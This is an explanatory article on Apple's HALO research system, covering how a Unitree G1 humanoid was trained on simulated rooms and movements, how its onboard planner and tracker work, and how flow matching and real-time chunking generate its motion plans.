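# Apple's HALO: a humanoid robot trained in simulation and tested in unfamiliar homes

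## What HALO is and what Apple reported

A research team at Apple developed HALO, a control system for humanoid robots. It lets a two-legged robot follow a request in ordinary language, such as "sit on the chair", in a room that nobody has scanned or mapped. The name stands for "Humanoid Autonomy, Learned in simulation, running Onboard". The robot learns its skills in simulated rooms and runs them on computers it carries.

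Eight Apple researchers posted *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili et al., 2026) on 4 November 2026. They report training HALO in 1,000 simulated homes, mostly single furnished rooms laid out by a program. They then ran it on a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, in six real places that were not used in training. The robot succeeded in 91% of 360 trials, averaged over six trained skills: walking to a named object, sitting on a chair, side-stepping through a half-open door, crouching under a table, crawling under a lower one, and pushing a box. None of these skills needs fingers, and HALO does not pick things up or turn door handles.

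The team also released its code, which covers data generation, model training and deployment, both in simulation and on the real robot, according to 金融界's *苹果披露人形机器人系统HALO，宇树G1的360次测试平均成功率91%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Other laboratories can therefore inspect the method, but repeating it would take a lot of computing power. IT之家's *苹果披露机器人HALO系统，360次单项任务测试平均成功率91%* (2026) reports that making the main training data took about 48 hours on 250 Nvidia H100 processors, and that training one of the networks then took 64 newer B200 processors.

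Many press reports put the 91% average success rate in the headline or summary. Spider's Web's Polish report *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) paired it with the 1,000 virtual homes in a two-sentence summary. Some headlines went further than the paper, including AppleInsider's *How a Mac mini powers a staggeringly capable robot without human training* (2026). The phrase "without human training" is wrong on a strict reading. The team removed the need for a person to act out each training example, but 第一财经's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026) had pointed out two days earlier that people still write the prompts and design the key poses for every new task, and that some of the movements started out as video or motion capture of people.

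### Why sitting down is harder than a backflip

Humanoid robots can already somersault, dance and run. Hu and colleagues call such machines "agile but blind". An engineer picks the movement in advance, the floor is flat and known, and the controller only has to reproduce a recording without falling over. To sit on an unfamiliar chair, a robot also has to work out which object in view the word "chair" refers to, then meet the seat at its actual height and position and shift its weight onto it without toppling.

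A neural network usually learns to do something like this from a great many examples. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets them. Each example here combines an image from the robot's viewpoint, an instruction, and the whole-body movement that carries out the instruction. Language models had so much to learn from because people already produce text and video for other reasons, but someone has to deliberately make robot recordings with all three parts.

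Researchers have mostly collected training examples by teleoperation, in which a computer records while a person controls the robot remotely, or with handheld and wearable capture devices. Either way, an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. The Chinese commentator 周 (2026), in *苹果憋了近10年的人形机器人，最后用上了宇树*, puts the market price of teleoperation at roughly 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. At that rate, a set as long as HALO's, which is about 300 hours, would cost 150,000 to 300,000 yuan. Apple could afford that, but it would be much harder to find a thousand differently furnished rooms to record in, or to collect another ten thousand hours if the first 300 proved too few. Apple's pipeline generates the rooms, movements and camera images in software, so the number of examples it can produce depends on how many processors the team can run.

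### The robot and its two computers

The G1 in these experiments weighs 37.56 kg with its added equipment and has 29 motorised joints. HALO uses two cameras. The Apple team fixed a wide-angle colour camera, an OAK-1W, to the head to cover about 120 degrees of the scene ahead. The robot's built-in camera, an Intel RealSense D435i, points downward and has a narrower view of 55 degrees. It supplies the depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance instead of a colour. Roboticists call the view from a robot's own cameras egocentric. HALO relies on this view alone to see its surroundings, without ceiling cameras, a motion-capture rig or a floor plan. Its remaining input is proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions, speeds and tilt, which comes from sensors in the joints and an inertial sensor in the pelvis.

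A Mac mini with an M4 Pro chip and 64 GB of memory sits in an enclosure on the robot's back and draws power from the robot. A network cable connects it to a second computer, a small Nvidia board called the Jetson Orin NX that Unitree installs at the factory. The two computers split three layers of software between them.

| Layer | Runs on | Input | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Mac mini | The request and a colour image | The next subtask | About once every 2 seconds |
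| Motion generator | Mac mini | The subtask and a colour image | A five-second motion plan | About 3 times a second |
| Motion tracker | Jetson Orin NX | The motion plan, depth image and proprioception | Target positions for 29 joints | 50 times a second |

The tracker, which keeps the robot upright, has its own computer because it must send a new command every 20 milliseconds. One decision by the orchestrator takes about 1.5 seconds when it shares the Mac with the motion generator, and a robot that waited that long in mid-stride would fall. The tracker therefore keeps working from the latest plan while the Mac prepares the next one. None of this needs an internet connection. An operator can choose to send the orchestrator's work to a larger model in the cloud, but the motion generator and the tracker always run on the robot.

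Suppose the robot is standing across the room from a chair and someone asks it to "sit on the chair". The orchestrator is a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text together and answers in text. Apple's team used an off-the-shelf one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave it a written list of eleven subtasks. From the request and the current colour image, it produces a sequence of subtasks, in this case walking to the chair and then sitting. If a table blocked the way, the sequence would begin with crouching under the table. The motion generator receives the first subtask as a short line of text, "walk to the chair", and combines it with the latest image to produce a motion plan, which is five seconds of intended joint angles and pelvis positions for the whole body. A new plan, computed from a fresh image, replaces this one about a third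 of a second later, so the robot normally carries out only the first part of each plan. Meanwhile, the tracker turns the plan into joint commands and corrects errors in the plan. The generator can misjudge the height or distance of the seat because it works from a flat colour image, whereas the tracker has the depth image. Once the robot has stopped with the chair close and in view, the orchestrator marks the walk as complete and sends the next subtask, "sit down on the chair". If the robot stops short, the orchestrator can repeat the walking subtask.

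### How the networks learn

Apple did not train the orchestrator. The two lower layers did need training, and the team used a different method for each.

The motion generator was trained by imitation learning. Each example pairs an image and an instruction with a finished movement, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its output is close to that movement. This method requires correct movements to copy, which the simulated examples provide.

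Nobody can write down the correct output for the motion tracker, such as the knee command for a robot halfway into a chair on a thick carpet. But it is easy to score an attempt by whether the robot fell and how far its body strayed from the plan, and reinforcement learning needs only that score. The network tries actions in a simulator, a formula scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. Over billions of simulated steps, this produces a policy, which is what roboticists call a trained network that turns observations into actions.

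The motion generator is a diffusion model, a type of model best known for making pictures. Engineers train one by mixing real examples with random noise and teaching the network to estimate how to get back to the clean version. To make something new, they start from pure noise and apply the network several times until a clean result appears. The method suits movement because there are usually several good ways to do a task. For example, a robot can pass a table on the left or on the right. A network that learned to predict the average of its examples could steer into the table, while a diffusion model tends to settle on one of the two routes. HALO also uses an existing diffusion model, Kimodo, to generate the body movements that go into the training examples. Engineers steer Kimodo with keyframes, which are fixed body poses that a generated movement must pass through or end in. For sitting,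 the last keyframe is a seated pose that the team recorded from a real G1.

A policy that works perfectly in simulation may fail immediately on a real robot, because real motors respond later and more weakly than their data sheets specify, carpets give way underfoot, and cameras blur. This problem is called the sim-to-real gap. The common remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary lighting, friction, delays, weights and other conditions during training, widely enough that the real world should fall within the range.

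Zero-shot transfer means that a policy works in a new setting with no further training there, and Hu and colleagues claim it for all six real places. The claim applies only to the rooms, because the team had already measured how the robot's motors behave, adjusted the simulator to match, and compared several versions of the software on the hardware. Limiting the claim this way seems fair for a system meant to enter strangers' homes, since a manufacturer can measure its own robot once but not every living room.

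This report also uses three terms from testing. A held-out room is a simulated room that the team kept out of training and used only for tests, so that the robot cannot score well by memorizing the furniture. An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one part of a system, such as the depth camera, and measures the effect. A confidence interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a count of successes. It matters most when the count is small. Five successes in ten tries is a 50% success rate, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76%.

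### Apple's other work on robots

HALO is not Apple's first paper on humanoids, though Zhang (2026), in *苹果罕见公布人形机器人进展，宇树 G1 背着一台跑千问的 Mac mini*, calls it a rare disclosure. In 2024, researchers from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University published ARMOR, which spread small distance sensors over a humanoid's arms to help it avoid collisions. *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy* followed in 2025 and addressed the same shortage of data as HALO, but with human demonstrations instead of simulation. People performed manual tasks while wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset. According to 9to5Mac, an app saved the video from one of the headset's cameras and tracked the wearer's head and hands. The project gathered about 25,000 human demonstrations and 1,500 robot ones. Human demonstrations are cheaper to collect than teleoperated ones, but a person still has to perform each one. AppleInsider's *Apple used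 human instructors with Apple Vision Pros to train humanoid robots* also mentions an earlier Apple research project, a robotic lamp.

The lamp is closer to what Apple reportedly plans to sell. In October 2026 the company launched HomeView, a $299 smart home display. Within days, Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple's next HomeView could debut as soon as next year*, relayed a Bloomberg report of a version with a robotic arm. On 2 November, The Information's *Inside Apple’s Slog to Create Its First Robot* described the device as a nine-inch screen that swivels on an arm and resembles the Pixar lamp. The article calls it the first robot Apple hopes to sell, describes progress as plodding, and says the new chief executive, John Ternus, wants the company to get serious about robots. The name is unsettled, and MacRumors' *Apple 'HomeView Ultra' With 9-Inch 360º Screen Detailed in New Report* (2026) mentions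 both "HomeView Ultra" and "HomeView Max". Kanchwala (2026), in *Apple Is Developing A Miniature Home Robot With A Swivelling 9-Inch Screen*, gives a target of 2027, with 2028 possible, and a price of around $1,000. The article also says Apple earlier considered a robot that follows its owner around on wheels and another that folds clothes, but doesn't say whether either got beyond an idea.

All of this is reporting about unreleased hardware. Apple has announced no humanoid, and no robot of any kind for sale. The Korean site KMUG, in *맥 미니를 탑재한 휴머노이드, 처음 보는 공간을 스스로 이동* (2026), describes HALO as a demonstration of a research system, not as Apple's own robot. This disappointed 周, because after nearly ten years of rumours people expected a machine that Apple had built from scratch. HALO instead combines a Unitree body, a model from Alibaba and a Mac mini mounted on the robot's back. 周 is right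 about the parts, but they are not a good reason to criticise the research, because the team's own contribution is the training data and the two networks that learned from them. Using a robot that anyone can buy makes that work easier for other laboratories to check.

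## How the training data were made in simulated rooms

Apple's team made HALO's training examples, which it calls episodes, mostly with three existing programs. Kimodo, from the chip company Nvidia, generated the movements. Infinigen, from Princeton University, built and furnished the rooms. A simulator, usually Nvidia's Isaac Sim, then replayed each movement inside a room and recorded what the head camera would have captured.

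An episode gives the angle of every joint 30 times a second but no forces, so the animated robot can move in ways that would make a real one fall over. The motion tracker has to handle those movements later.

Hu and colleagues generated 50,000 episodes of sitting alone, and following one of them is the easiest way to see how the pipeline works.

### Generating a walk, a turn and a sit

The program starts with only a chair, without a room around it. It places the robot 1.5 to 3 metres from the seat, within 70 degrees of the direction the chair faces, and plans a path to a point 55 centimetres in front of the seat. The planner treats the robot as a unicycle, which can roll forward and turn but cannot slide sideways, so the path is a smooth curve.

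At the end of the path, the robot has to turn its back to the chair and sit, so the team splits the task into three segments and gives Kimodo a separate text prompt for each: walk forward, turn around, sit on the chair. Kimodo also accepts constraints on the body. During the walk, the body has to pass over 20 waypoints, which are spots on the floor along the planned path, each at a given moment. The last segment has to end in a keyframe of the seated robot, attached to the chair's position, so that the movement finishes on the seat.

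The turn and the sit each last 50 frames, or about 1.7 seconds. An average sitting episode lasts 7.1 seconds, which leaves nearly four seconds for the walk. Each segment starts from the last frame of the previous one, and the program smooths the join by blending three frames on either side.

Rempe, Petrovich and colleagues (2026), in *Kimodo*, describe how the model handles these constraints. Like other diffusion models it starts from noise, in this case a sequence of random poses, and cleans it up over 100 steps. Before each step, the software overwrites the noisy values with the required ones wherever there is a waypoint or a keyframe:

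$$\tilde{x}_t = m \odot x_{\text{target}} + (1 - m) \odot x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy movement, $x_{\text{target}}$ holds the required values, and the mask $m$ is 1 where a value is fixed and 0 elsewhere. The seated pose is therefore fixed from the first step, and the model fills in a movement that leads to it.

A second mechanism controls how closely the movement follows its instructions. At each step Kimodo makes three predictions of the clean movement: one from the text alone ($D_{\text{text}}$), one from the constraints alone ($D_{\text{con}}$) and one from neither ($D_0$). It then combines them:

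$$\hat{x} = D_0 + w_{\text{text}}(D_{\text{text}} - D_0) + w_{\text{con}}(D_{\text{con}} - D_0)$$

Apple's team set both weights to 2.0, Kimodo's default. This doubles the difference that the prompt makes to the prediction and the difference that the path and keyframes make.

Even so, the movement doesn't hit its targets exactly. Rempe and colleagues measured average errors of 3.2 centimetres at full-body keyframes and 3.6 centimetres along waypoints and paths, using a human skeleton instead of the G1's. That is accurate enough for walking across a room but less so for sitting, where a three-centimetre error can leave the pelvis above the cushion.

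### Checking the movements

Kimodo has no model of weight or contact. In the movements it generates, a foot can sink through the floor or slide along it while it should be supporting the body, and both feet can leave the ground in the middle of an ordinary step. Rempe and colleagues found that, in one of their test sets, feet that should have been still moved at an average of 3.9 centimetres per second in generated movements, compared with 2.2 in recordings of real people.

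Apple's program looks for such faults by calculating the position of each body part from the joint angles and then applying geometric tests. Sitting has 33 tests, which cover sliding feet, hops, pauses, how far the torso leans, whether any joint exceeds its limits, and the height of the final seated pose, among other things. The team treats 23 of them as hard checks. A candidate passes if it fails none of these and has a weighted score of at least 0.75.

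The program generates 16 walks at once and keeps the best, then generates the turn and the sit. If either still fails after two retries, it goes back and generates new walks, for up to six rounds. This is practical because Kimodo generates a single movement in 2 to 5 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

After the sixth round, the program keeps the best sequence, even if it fails. Of the 50,000 sitting episodes, 77% passed all the hard checks. The team trained on 25,349 episodes taken at even intervals from the full set, whether or not they had passed. If the failures were spread evenly, about 5,800 of the sitting episodes used for training fail at least one hard check.

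Hu and colleagues write that HALO discards invalid trajectories. This is true of crouching and crawling, for which the program generates 20 candidates, applies 21 checks, and drops the episode if no candidate passes. It is only partly true of sitting, because the program ranks the candidates and sometimes has to accept a bad one. Movements through doors went through no such filter.

This may not do much harm. Some failures are probably small, and the tracker learns separately how to keep a body upright when the plan is imperfect. But the team's ablations don't include a version trained only on clean episodes, so it's hard to tell how much the other 23% hurt performance.

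### What the 1,000 "homes" are

The episode has a robot and a chair and now needs a room. Infinigen makes rooms by procedural generation, meaning that a program builds them from rules and random numbers, without scans of real rooms or models made by artists. *Infinigen Indoors* (Raistrick, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes 79 small programs that each generate one kind of object. The table program, for instance, can vary the table's length, height and material each time it runs.

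Arranging the furniture is a separate problem, handled by a method called simulated annealing. People write the rules, such as placing chairs symmetrically around a table or leaving free space in front of appliances. A solver then randomly adds, deletes, moves or rotates objects and calculates a penalty for how badly each new arrangement breaks the rules. It always accepts a change that lowers the penalty. If a change raises the penalty by $\Delta$, the solver accepts it with probability $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\tau$ falls from 0.25 to 0.001 during the run. A change with a $\Delta$ of 0.1 has a 67% chance of acceptance at the start and practically none at the end. Accepting some worse arrangements early helps the solver get out of mediocre ones that no single change would improve.

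Apple's team used Infinigen to generate 1,000 training "homes", all of them single rectangular rooms with sides of 3.5 to 9.5 metres, though Infinigen can generate whole houses with several floors and staircases between them. Of the rooms, 45% are living rooms, 30% are offices and 25% are bedrooms. Each has 20 to 80 objects, two or three windows, up to two rugs and one of four floor materials. A single room has no doorway to practise on, so the team generated another 966 scenes with two or more rooms for the door skill.

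The team started generating 1,200 single rooms, but 22 never finished because the furniture solver hung or crashed. Of the remaining 1,178, the team used 1,000 for training and held out 178, then used 100 of the held-out rooms for simulated tests.

The "thousand homes" are better described as a thousand rooms. They include offices but no kitchens, bathrooms or corridors. This matters less than it might seem for these skills, since a sitting episode lasts about seven seconds and covers a few metres of floor. It would matter a great deal for a robot that had to fetch something from another floor. The exact number of rooms is not critical either, because most of the benefit in the simulated tests came with the first hundred.

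### Fitting the movement into a room

To place the sitting episode, the program divides the room's floor into 10-centimetre squares and marks each one free or occupied. It then moves the path and the chair around the floor as one rigid piece, trying up to 800 free squares with 24 headings each. It accepts the first placement where the chair fits and the robot's pelvis stays at least 35 centimetres from every obstacle. The program checks only the pelvis, every tenth of a second, so the 35-centimetre margin must also leave room for the arms and legs.

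The planner drew the path before there was any furniture, and the program then looked for a place where the path happened to be clear. The accepted paths avoid obstacles, and a network can learn from them to steer through free space. But they are all short, smooth curves towards a chair, so this procedure would never produce a long detour around a sofa.

Doors need a different method because the movement has to line up with the doorway. The program fixes the movement to the door and removes any furniture in the way. Every door in the training data therefore has a clear approach, which a real bedroom door may not have.

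### Lighting 32 million images

The simulator then replays the movement with a virtual camera on the robot's head. The camera has the same lens, resolution and 25-degree downward tilt as the real one. The remaining step is to make the images look enough like a real room.

Path tracing renders images realistically by following rays of light as they bounce between surfaces. In the graphics program Blender, this took 13.2 seconds per image. The corpus has 296.3 hours of video at 30 frames a second, or 32 million images. Path tracing them all would take about 117,000 hours, which is over 13 years on one processor or almost 20 days on 250. Isaac Sim's real-time renderer needs only 56 to 87 milliseconds per image, which cuts the total to between 500 and 770 hours, or two to three hours on 250 processors.

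To get most of the realism at the faster speed, the team baked the lighting. Blender calculated once how much light reached each surface of a room, directly and by reflection, and stored the result as a texture, an image wrapped around the object. The team then used eight path-traced views of the room to correct the parts of the textures visible in them. Each surface displayed its stored colours, including shadows and highlights, so the simulator had much less light to calculate as the robot moved through the room.

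Baking takes a median of 38.5 minutes per room, or roughly 640 processor-hours for 1,000 rooms. Baking and rendering together take 1,100 to 1,400 hours, not counting the baking of the extra door scenes. Path tracing every image would have taken about a hundred times as long.

Because stored light doesn't change when the camera moves, reflections in glass, mirrors and screens look wrong. The team made all wooden surfaces matte, which halved the error in a test room. It also left out the ceilings because closed rooms looked too dark, and relied on the camera's downward tilt to keep most of the missing ceiling out of view.

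Hu and colleagues compared the baked images with path-traced ones from viewpoints that the baking had not used, and the two were close. The median error was 3.8 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255, about 1.5%. Path tracing uses random sampling, so even two path-traced images of the same view differ by about 1 level. The comparison doesn't measure how closely either kind of image matches a photograph of a real room.

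Real rooms also look different in the morning and at night, so the program uses domain randomization to vary how the simulated rooms look. For sitting, doors and pushing, it alters the finished images by changing their exposure, contrast and tint and adding blur and camera noise. For the other three skills, it varies the brightness and colour of a dome of light around the room. The baked shadows don't move in either case, so the sunlight in a given room always comes from the same side.

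The program stores each episode as a random seed and a record of where the movement was placed. If Apple changed the robot's camera, the team could render all the episodes again without generating new movements.

### What the corpus contains

The finished corpus has 162,698 episodes, divided among the six skills.

| Skill | Instruction in the data | Source of the key poses | Episodes | Hours | Average length |
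|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit | "sit arm_chair" | Joint readings from a real G1 | 25,349 | 50.0 | 7.1 s |
| Go to an object | "walk to" an armchair, basketball, box, man or trashbin | A standing pose | 50,000 | 47.1 | 3.4 s |
| Pass a half-open door | "Go through the half-open door" | Poses edited by hand | 29,207 | 50.0 | 6.2 s |
| Crouch | "crouch under the table" | Phone video, edited by hand | 19,369 | 49.2 | 9.1 s |
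| Crawl | "crawl under the table" | Phone video, edited by hand | 19,066 | 50.0 | 9.4 s |
| Push a box | "push box" | Motion capture of a person | 19,707 | 50.0 | 9.1 s |
| All six | Ten instructions | | 162,698 | 296.3 | 6.6 s |

The instructions are the least varied part of the training data. There are only ten, one for each skill except walking, which has one for each of its five target objects. The data don't include alternative phrasings such as "take a seat" or "have a rest". HALO can accept free wording because it uses vision-language models that other people trained on enormous amounts of text and images. Even the short commands that the orchestrator sends to the motion generator mostly differ from the training instructions. "Crouch under the table" is the same in both, but "sit arm_chair" becomes "sit down on the chair", and the pretrained model has to treat the two as equivalent.

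The movements within each skill are also fairly uniform. The doors stand open by 30 to 45 degrees, and the robot always gets through with three sideways steps. It crawls under tables between 0.70 and 1.05 metres high and crouches under tables between 1.05 and 1.40 metres high. In the person-following data, the person is always the same digital man. Most of the variety is in the rooms, starting positions and lighting, which software can vary without human help.

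### What the data cost

Apple ran 250 H100 processors for 48 hours to make the main corpus, a total of 12,000 processor-hours, or about 40 for each hour of data.

More detailed figures from Hu and colleagues make this number seem a little less reliable. Generating and rendering the 50,000 sitting episodes, and running the images through the vision-language model in advance, took about 9 hours on 250 processors. The episodes add up to roughly 99 hours, so each hour of data required about 23 processor-hours. However, the team used only half of the episodes, which raises the figure to about 45 processor-hours for each hour of data used.

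Generating the 1,178 rooms took 26 hours on up to 300 processors, or at most 7,800 processor-hours (6.6 per room). This is surprisingly slow, because *Sceniris* (2025), which presents a faster scene generator, reports that Infinigen takes no more than 10 minutes to generate a living room. Perhaps many of the 300 processors were idle, or Apple's figure includes the baking. Hu and colleagues don't specify whether the 48 hours include generating the rooms. If they don't, the total could be as high as 19,800 processor-hours, or 67 for each hour of data. However, anyone who wants more episodes can reuse the same rooms.

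Simulation may not be cheaper than paying people to steer robots remotely. 周 puts the price of teleoperation at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. Simulation takes 40 processor-hours per hour of data, so it would break even with that range if an H100 costs between 12.5 and 25 yuan an hour to run. The pipeline produced about six hours of data per hour, which seven people steering seven robots around the clock could in principle match.

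The case for simulation therefore depends more on the supply of new rooms and the ease of adding processors than on the price of the first 300 hours. 周 estimates that the public data for teaching robots to handle objects already run to several hundred thousand hours, so HALO's corpus is not unusually large.

### Where people did the work

The processors ran for those 48 hours without human intervention, but people had done a good deal of work beforehand. AppleInsider's phrase "without human training" omits that work.

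For pushing, the team had a motion-capture recording of a person pushing a box about half a metre on each side. For each episode, the program generates ten walks, picks the one whose gait is closest to the recorded person's, and joins it to the recording with a bridge of 9 to 11 frames, about a third of a second. A person therefore acted out the central part of this skill, and the program reused that recording 19,707 times, with different approaches and in different rooms.

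The motions for crouching and crawling began as phone videos of a person going under a table. GVHMR software reconstructed the person's movements in three dimensions, and GMR software converted them to the G1's proportions. The team then manually corrected the resulting keyframes, six for each of the two skills, and manually edited the five keyframes for the door. For every skill, someone also had to choose the sequence of segments and write the prompts.

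The tools also depend on human work. Kimodo learned from 700 hours of studio motion capture, more than twice the length of the corpus it helped to make for HALO. For those recordings, 170 people walked, danced, fought and did everyday chores, and people wrote descriptions of the actions. For Infinigen, Raistrick and colleagues wrote 79 object generators and the rules for arranging furniture in living rooms, dining rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and warehouses. They estimated that each type of room needs about 15 lines of code of its own. Their list doesn't include bedrooms or offices, so somebody must have written those rules later.

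Some of this counts less against the claim than the rest. Both tools are public, and their makers don't have to do any more work when Apple generates another hour of sitting data. Hu and colleagues sensibly limit their claim, writing that their pipeline "removes the operator from data collection, but not from task design". They accept that the robot's repertoire can grow only as fast as people design new tasks.

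The team does not report how long the design work took for the first six skills, so readers cannot estimate the total work needed to add a seventh. The design work would be trivial next to 12,000 processor-hours if it took an afternoon of posing keyframes, but not if it took several weeks of trial and error. The design time would also depend on the skill. The recordings behind Kimodo contain no finger movements, so for any skill that involves grasping, the team would first have to find another source of hand motion.

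## How the robot plans its next five seconds of movement

The motion generator learns from the simulated episodes to produce its own movements. Its task is harder than Kimodo's was in making those episodes. Apple's program gave Kimodo the path and the seated pose as coordinates, while the motion generator has to locate the chair from only a picture and a short command.

### From a picture and a command to 5,400 numbers

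The generator consists of an encoder, which turns the picture and the command into internal features, and a decoder, which turns those features into a motion plan.

The encoder is Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller relative of the vision-language model that Apple's team uses as the orchestrator. Qwen, the Alibaba group that developed both models, lists two billion parameters in 24 layers for the base version. Apple's team kept the encoder's parameters fixed while training HALO. The software shrinks the head camera's image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to the encoder with a command such as "walk to the chair".

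The encoder turns the image into 64 tokens and the command into up to 96 more. A token is a small piece of the input, which the network represents as a list of numbers (2,048 here). A vision-language model normally uses the output of its last layer to choose the next word of an answer. HALO skips that step. Two small trainable layers reduce each token to 512 numbers, which then go to the decoder.

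The decoder is a diffusion transformer that Apple's team trained from scratch. Transformers are the networks behind most language models, and their tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Each of the decoder's tokens represents one frame, or a thirtieth of a second, of the plan. In each of the decoder's eight blocks, these tokens get information from one another, which keeps the movement coherent, and from the encoder's tokens, which tie the movement to the room and the command. The decoder and the two small layers have 49.3 million parameters in total, about a fortieth as many as the encoder. Keeping the decoder small saves time because it has to run repeatedly for each plan, while the encoder runs only once.

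Each five-second plan has 150 frames of 36 numbers. In each frame, 29 numbers are joint angles, three give the pelvis's position and four give its orientation. The pelvis values are relative to where the pelvis was at the start of the plan, so a chair two metres ahead requires the same plan in any room, and the generator doesn't need a map.

The generator uses only the latest image. If the chair goes out of view, nothing in the new image shows that it is still there, a weakness Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

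### Flow matching with one number

Apple's team trained the decoder by flow matching, which *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) treats as a specific form of diffusion model. The method starts with a finished plan $x_1$ from the training data and some random noise $x_0$, and mixes them:

$$x_s = s\,x_1 + (1 - s)\,x_0$$

As $s$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from pure noise, $x_0$, to the clean plan, $x_1$, at a constant velocity of $x_1 - x_0$. Training adjusts the network to estimate this velocity from the mixture and $s$.

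Suppose a plan were just one number, where +1 means the robot passes a table on the right, −1 means it passes on the left, and 0 means it walks into the table. Half the training examples go right and half go left. If the program draws an example with $x_1 = 1$, noise $x_0 = 0.5$ and $s = 0.4$, the mixture is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the correct velocity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it draws the same noise with an example that goes left, the correct velocity is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5.

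At $s = 0$ the network's input is only the noise, 0.5, which fits both examples equally well. Training penalises the squared error, so the best output is −0.5, the average of 0.5 and −1.5. *How Generative Models Generate*, a 2026 guide, explains that in general the network learns the mean velocity of all the training paths that pass through a given point.

This looks like a mistake, because a full step from 0.5 at a velocity of −0.5 ends at 0, in the table. The remedy is to take small steps and compute a new velocity after each one. HALO takes 15:

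$$x_{s + 1/15} = x_s + \tfrac{1}{15}\,v(x_s, s)$$

In this toy example, with noise from a standard bell curve, the ideal velocity has an exact formula:

$$v(x, s) = \frac{\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{s\,x}{(1-s)^2}\right) - x}{1 - s}$$

Starting from 0.5, the 15 steps give these values:

| Steps taken | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

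The value drifts towards the table at first and then turns away. As $s$ grows, the mixture contains less noise, so a positive value is increasingly likely to have come from an example that went to the right, and the average velocity shifts in that direction. Starting from −0.5 gives the mirror image and ends at −1. The random starting noise therefore determines which way the robot goes.

Every path used in training is straight, but the network can give only one velocity for each combination of $x$ and $s$, so the paths it produces bend. Because they bend, one big step isn't enough. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) describes the same bending in general terms.

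A network trained to predict the finished plan directly would output 0 straight away. When Apple's team tried that kind of decoder in simulation, the robot usually failed to sit down. However, the change also removed the smooth joins between plans.

### Training on whole plans

For a real plan, $x_1$ and $x_0$ each contain 5,400 numbers, and the program mixes all of the noisy ones with the same $s$. It first rescales the joint angles and pelvis positions to a common spread, so that a joint with a wide swing doesn't dominate the error. The quantity that training minimises is

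$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{36 \times 135}\sum_{\tau=16}^{150}\left\lVert v(\tilde{x}_s, \tilde{s}, c)_\tau - (x_1 - x_0)_\tau\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $c$ stands for the encoder's features and $\tau$ for the frame. The formula averages the squared error in the velocity over 4,860 numbers. It leaves out the first 15 frames, which the program keeps clean so the network can learn to continue from them. The tildes on $x_s$ and $s$ mark this change to the inputs.

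The program also makes cleaner mixtures more often than noisier ones, because it draws $s$ from a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution, which puts about 65% of the draws above 0.5.

The team trained on 31.0 million examples from a corpus of 32 million frames, so almost every frame must serve as the starting point of an example. The walking episodes last only 3.4 seconds on average, so many five-second targets have to run past the end of the recording, presumably with the robot standing still. Training went through the examples 50 times in batches of 5,120, or about 300,000 updates. Because the encoder was frozen, the team could run each image through Qwen once and reuse the stored features.

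### Joining one plan to the next

The Mac computes each plan while the tracker is still following the previous one. If the robot waited for each new plan, it would have to hold its last pose for about 0.15 seconds, possibly with one foot in the air. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes the same problem in robot arms, where the pauses slow the work and alter the arm's motion.

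Even without the pauses, consecutive plans can conflict because each starts from fresh noise. Black and colleagues give the example of a robot whose current plan passes above an obstacle and whose next plan passes below it. Both plans are good, but switching from one to the other requires a violent acceleration, and averaging them can produce a worse movement than either.

Their solution, real-time chunking, freezes the part of the old plan that the robot will carry out anyway while the computer is busy. It then generates the rest of the new plan to fit, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. In the original version this happens entirely at inference time, that is, while the finished network is running. After each step, the software extrapolates to the finished plan:

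$$\hat{x}_1 = x_s + (1 - s)\,v(x_s, s)$$

It compares the beginning of this estimate with the frozen frames, calculates how changing $x_s$ would reduce the mismatch, and adds a correction to the velocity. The calculation uses backpropagation, which is normally used in training, and adds computation at every step. The correction pulls the plan towards the frozen frames but may not make it match them.

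HALO uses a later method, which *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced to avoid the extra work. The method teaches the network during training to continue a plan that has already begun. In HALO's version, the first 15 frames of each training example stay clean while the other 135 receive noise. Each frame has its own value of $s$, which is 1 for the clean frames, so the network can tell them from the noisy ones.

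The robot's software copies the next 15 frames (half a second) of the current plan into the start of the new one. It fills the remaining 4.5 seconds with noise and runs the 15 denoising steps, which need no backpropagation, restoring the copied frames after each step.

Black and colleagues compared the two methods on robot arms that built cardboard boxes and made espresso. With five steps per plan on a remote H100 processor, the total delay averaged 108 milliseconds for training-time conditioning and 135 for inference-time correction. The arms performed about equally well with both. In a simulated benchmark, training-time conditioning did better when the delay was at least two control steps, and very slightly worse when it was shorter. HALO has more to gain from the faster method because it takes three times as many steps per plan on a much weaker processor. In Apple's simulated sitting tests,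 training-time conditioning performed much better.

Hu and colleagues object that inference-time correction doesn't mathematically guarantee continuity, but their own method guarantees it only for the copied frames. Whether frame 16 follows smoothly from frame 15 depends on what the network has learned. The advantage of their method is that the robot switches plans within the copied frames, where the old and new plans are identical, and that the network was trained on millions of examples of the later join.

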